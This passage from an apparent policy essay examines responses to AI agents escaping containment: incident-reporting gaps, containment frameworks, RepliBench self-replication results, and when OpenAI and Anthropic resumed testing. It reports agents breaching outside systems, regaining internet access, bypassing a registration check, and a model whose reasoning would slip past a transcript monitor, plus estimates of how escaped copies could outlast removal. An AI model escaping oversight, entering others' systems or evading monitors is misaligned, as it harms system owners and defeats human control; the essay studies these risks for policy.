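California's law probably would not have covered a breach like the Australian one. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and an agent that reads unpublished statistics causes none of these. The deadlines also generally run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that doesn't search its own records may never face one.

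A bigger gap is that these reports go to governments rather than to the organisation whose system the agent entered, which needs the information most. Ordinary data-protection laws don't fill this gap well, because they usually require whoever holds the personal data to give notice, and the holder can't report a break-in it doesn't know about. Requiring the developer to tell the victim directly, as soon as it knows which system its agent entered, would have helped Services Australia more than a faster report to California.

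### If a system gets away

In all of these incidents the developer could still switch the model off. Plans for a system that has truly escaped are more speculative.

Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, "threat neutralization" and recovery. Containment stops the system from doing further harm, and neutralization removes it. Recovery comes last because restoring the networks while the system survives would let it carry on. The framework has three levels of severity. Class 0 measures disrupt no more than a single data centre, Class 1 involves shutting down computing clusters or parts of the network, and Class 2 means an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power. A government should move up a level only when the harm from the incident exceeds roughly the harm the response would cause.

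OpenAI's July incident would be Class 0 on this scale, which shows that even the lowest level can involve a lot of work. The response to an incident at the highest level could endanger billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare food supplies and backup power, partly so that leaders would be willing to use the stronger measures.

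The weak point is knowing when to lift the measures taken against a hostile AI. Gruetzemacher would bring systems back in a diagnostic safe mode and keep each measure in place until people have verified that the threat is gone, but the framework does not cover how to verify this. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the surest alternatives are to keep some measures indefinitely or replace the affected hardware, both of which would be enormously expensive.

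Zhang and colleagues base their proposal on China's emergency management system, which by law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Under the proposal, developers would have to publish in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. During an emergency, developers would restrict access to the model, and companies that rent out computing power would look for signs that a model is copying itself and cut off its hardware. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame, and staff would regularly rehearse past incidents.

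An established system helps because officials already know who is in charge. But the proposal is mostly about prevention. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a fire-resistant building code rather than a fire escape, and it offers little on how to find and remove an autonomous system that has already escaped.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, assesses three emergency measures for the most extreme case, an AI that has spread around the world. According to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the paper concludes that none is reliable and that each carries severe limits and risks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that rehearsed the decisions involved, with four groups playing senior American officials advising on a global cyberattack by rogue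 agents.

It is still unclear whether agents could keep copies of themselves running while people hunted for them. Published tests have mostly measured whether an agent can make a copy, which is easier than keeping one running. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a set of tasks such as renting servers, obtaining money and copying model weights. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries. It did worse at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would last.

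Those results are out of date, and the 2026 incidents suggest that the obstacles have shrunk. Claude Mythos 5 could not get a phone number it needed to register for a service, so it found a way to register without one. OpenAI's agents regained internet access two days after the company rebuilt the service they had used. But OpenAI's agents were preserving access and shared files, not copies of their own weights. Anthropic reports that Claude did not try to copy itself out in any of its first three incidents. None of this tests whether a copy could survive a determined search.

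Escaped copies of a model would survive if they multiplied at least as fast as defenders removed them. If their number doubled every ten days, defenders would have to remove about 7% of them each day to keep it steady. That may be feasible for a very large model, which needs expensive hardware that somebody pays for and can inspect. It would be much harder for a small model that runs on ordinary computers, or for dormant copies, which use no computing power and so are hard to notice.

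### Deciding to restart

The United States resumed its flights of armed bombers too easily after Palomares. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, already wanted to end the routine flights, mainly to save money. The military objected, and the two sides settled on a smaller programme of four bombers a day. Two years after Palomares, one of those bombers crashed at Thule. The Air Force took nuclear weapons off the flights the next day and ended the routine flights that year.

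Reese lists three official reasons for the decision: the accidents, the rising cost, and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. The Thule accident prompted the final decision, but the missiles had made it much easier. After Damascus, by contrast, the Air Force still wanted its Titan II missiles. It never put the wrecked silo back into service, but it kept the remaining missiles on alert and retired the last of them in 1987.

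OpenAI made the same kind of mistake as the one after Palomares when it restarted its cyber evaluations too soon, on 7 July. It had fixed a software flaw but not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI was stricter after the second shutdown. It moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their old locations and began replacing the keys that protected them. It decides separately for each type of work whether a model may run again, and requires limits on the environment and network, suitable instructions, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI has not published the standard that each safeguard has to meet.

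Anthropic had resumed its evaluations by 31 August, less than six weeks after it stopped them. It had added a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved, and tell the model what it may not touch. Anthropic also left some high-risk training environments off until someone could review them by hand.

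This restart came before METR's investigation and before Anthropic had finished its own. It relied on better containment rather than evidence that the models had changed. In later simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Relying on containment is reasonable for a test meant to show what a model will do, but safety then depends on how well the containment works. In Anthropic's tests, which drew on the first three incidents, its new blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A different monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.

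Both companies decided internally whether to restart. OpenAI plans to specify who may approve a restart, and has put its corrective measures before an internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board. That is better than leaving the decision to the team running the tests, which may be under pressure to finish before a product launch. But the board's interests can still differ from the public's, particularly when the next test could break into somebody else's system.

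In other industries, regulators make this decision instead of the company. The American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and did not let it carry passengers again until November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the regulator tested the result. California likewise controls the permits that a robotaxi company needs to return to the road. No American regulator appears to have comparable power over a company's internal tests of an AI model.

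It would be more practical to require a government's approval to resume testing only when an agent has entered an outsider's system. Requiring it after every pause would be excessive, since most alarms will turn out to be minor and few officials could judge the evidence. For smaller incidents, someone inside the company could give approval, provided they do not need the test results and can see what responders failed to find as well as what they fixed. Work could then resume in stages, with the riskiest tests last, on the same principle as a drone that regains its permissions only after a run of good readings.
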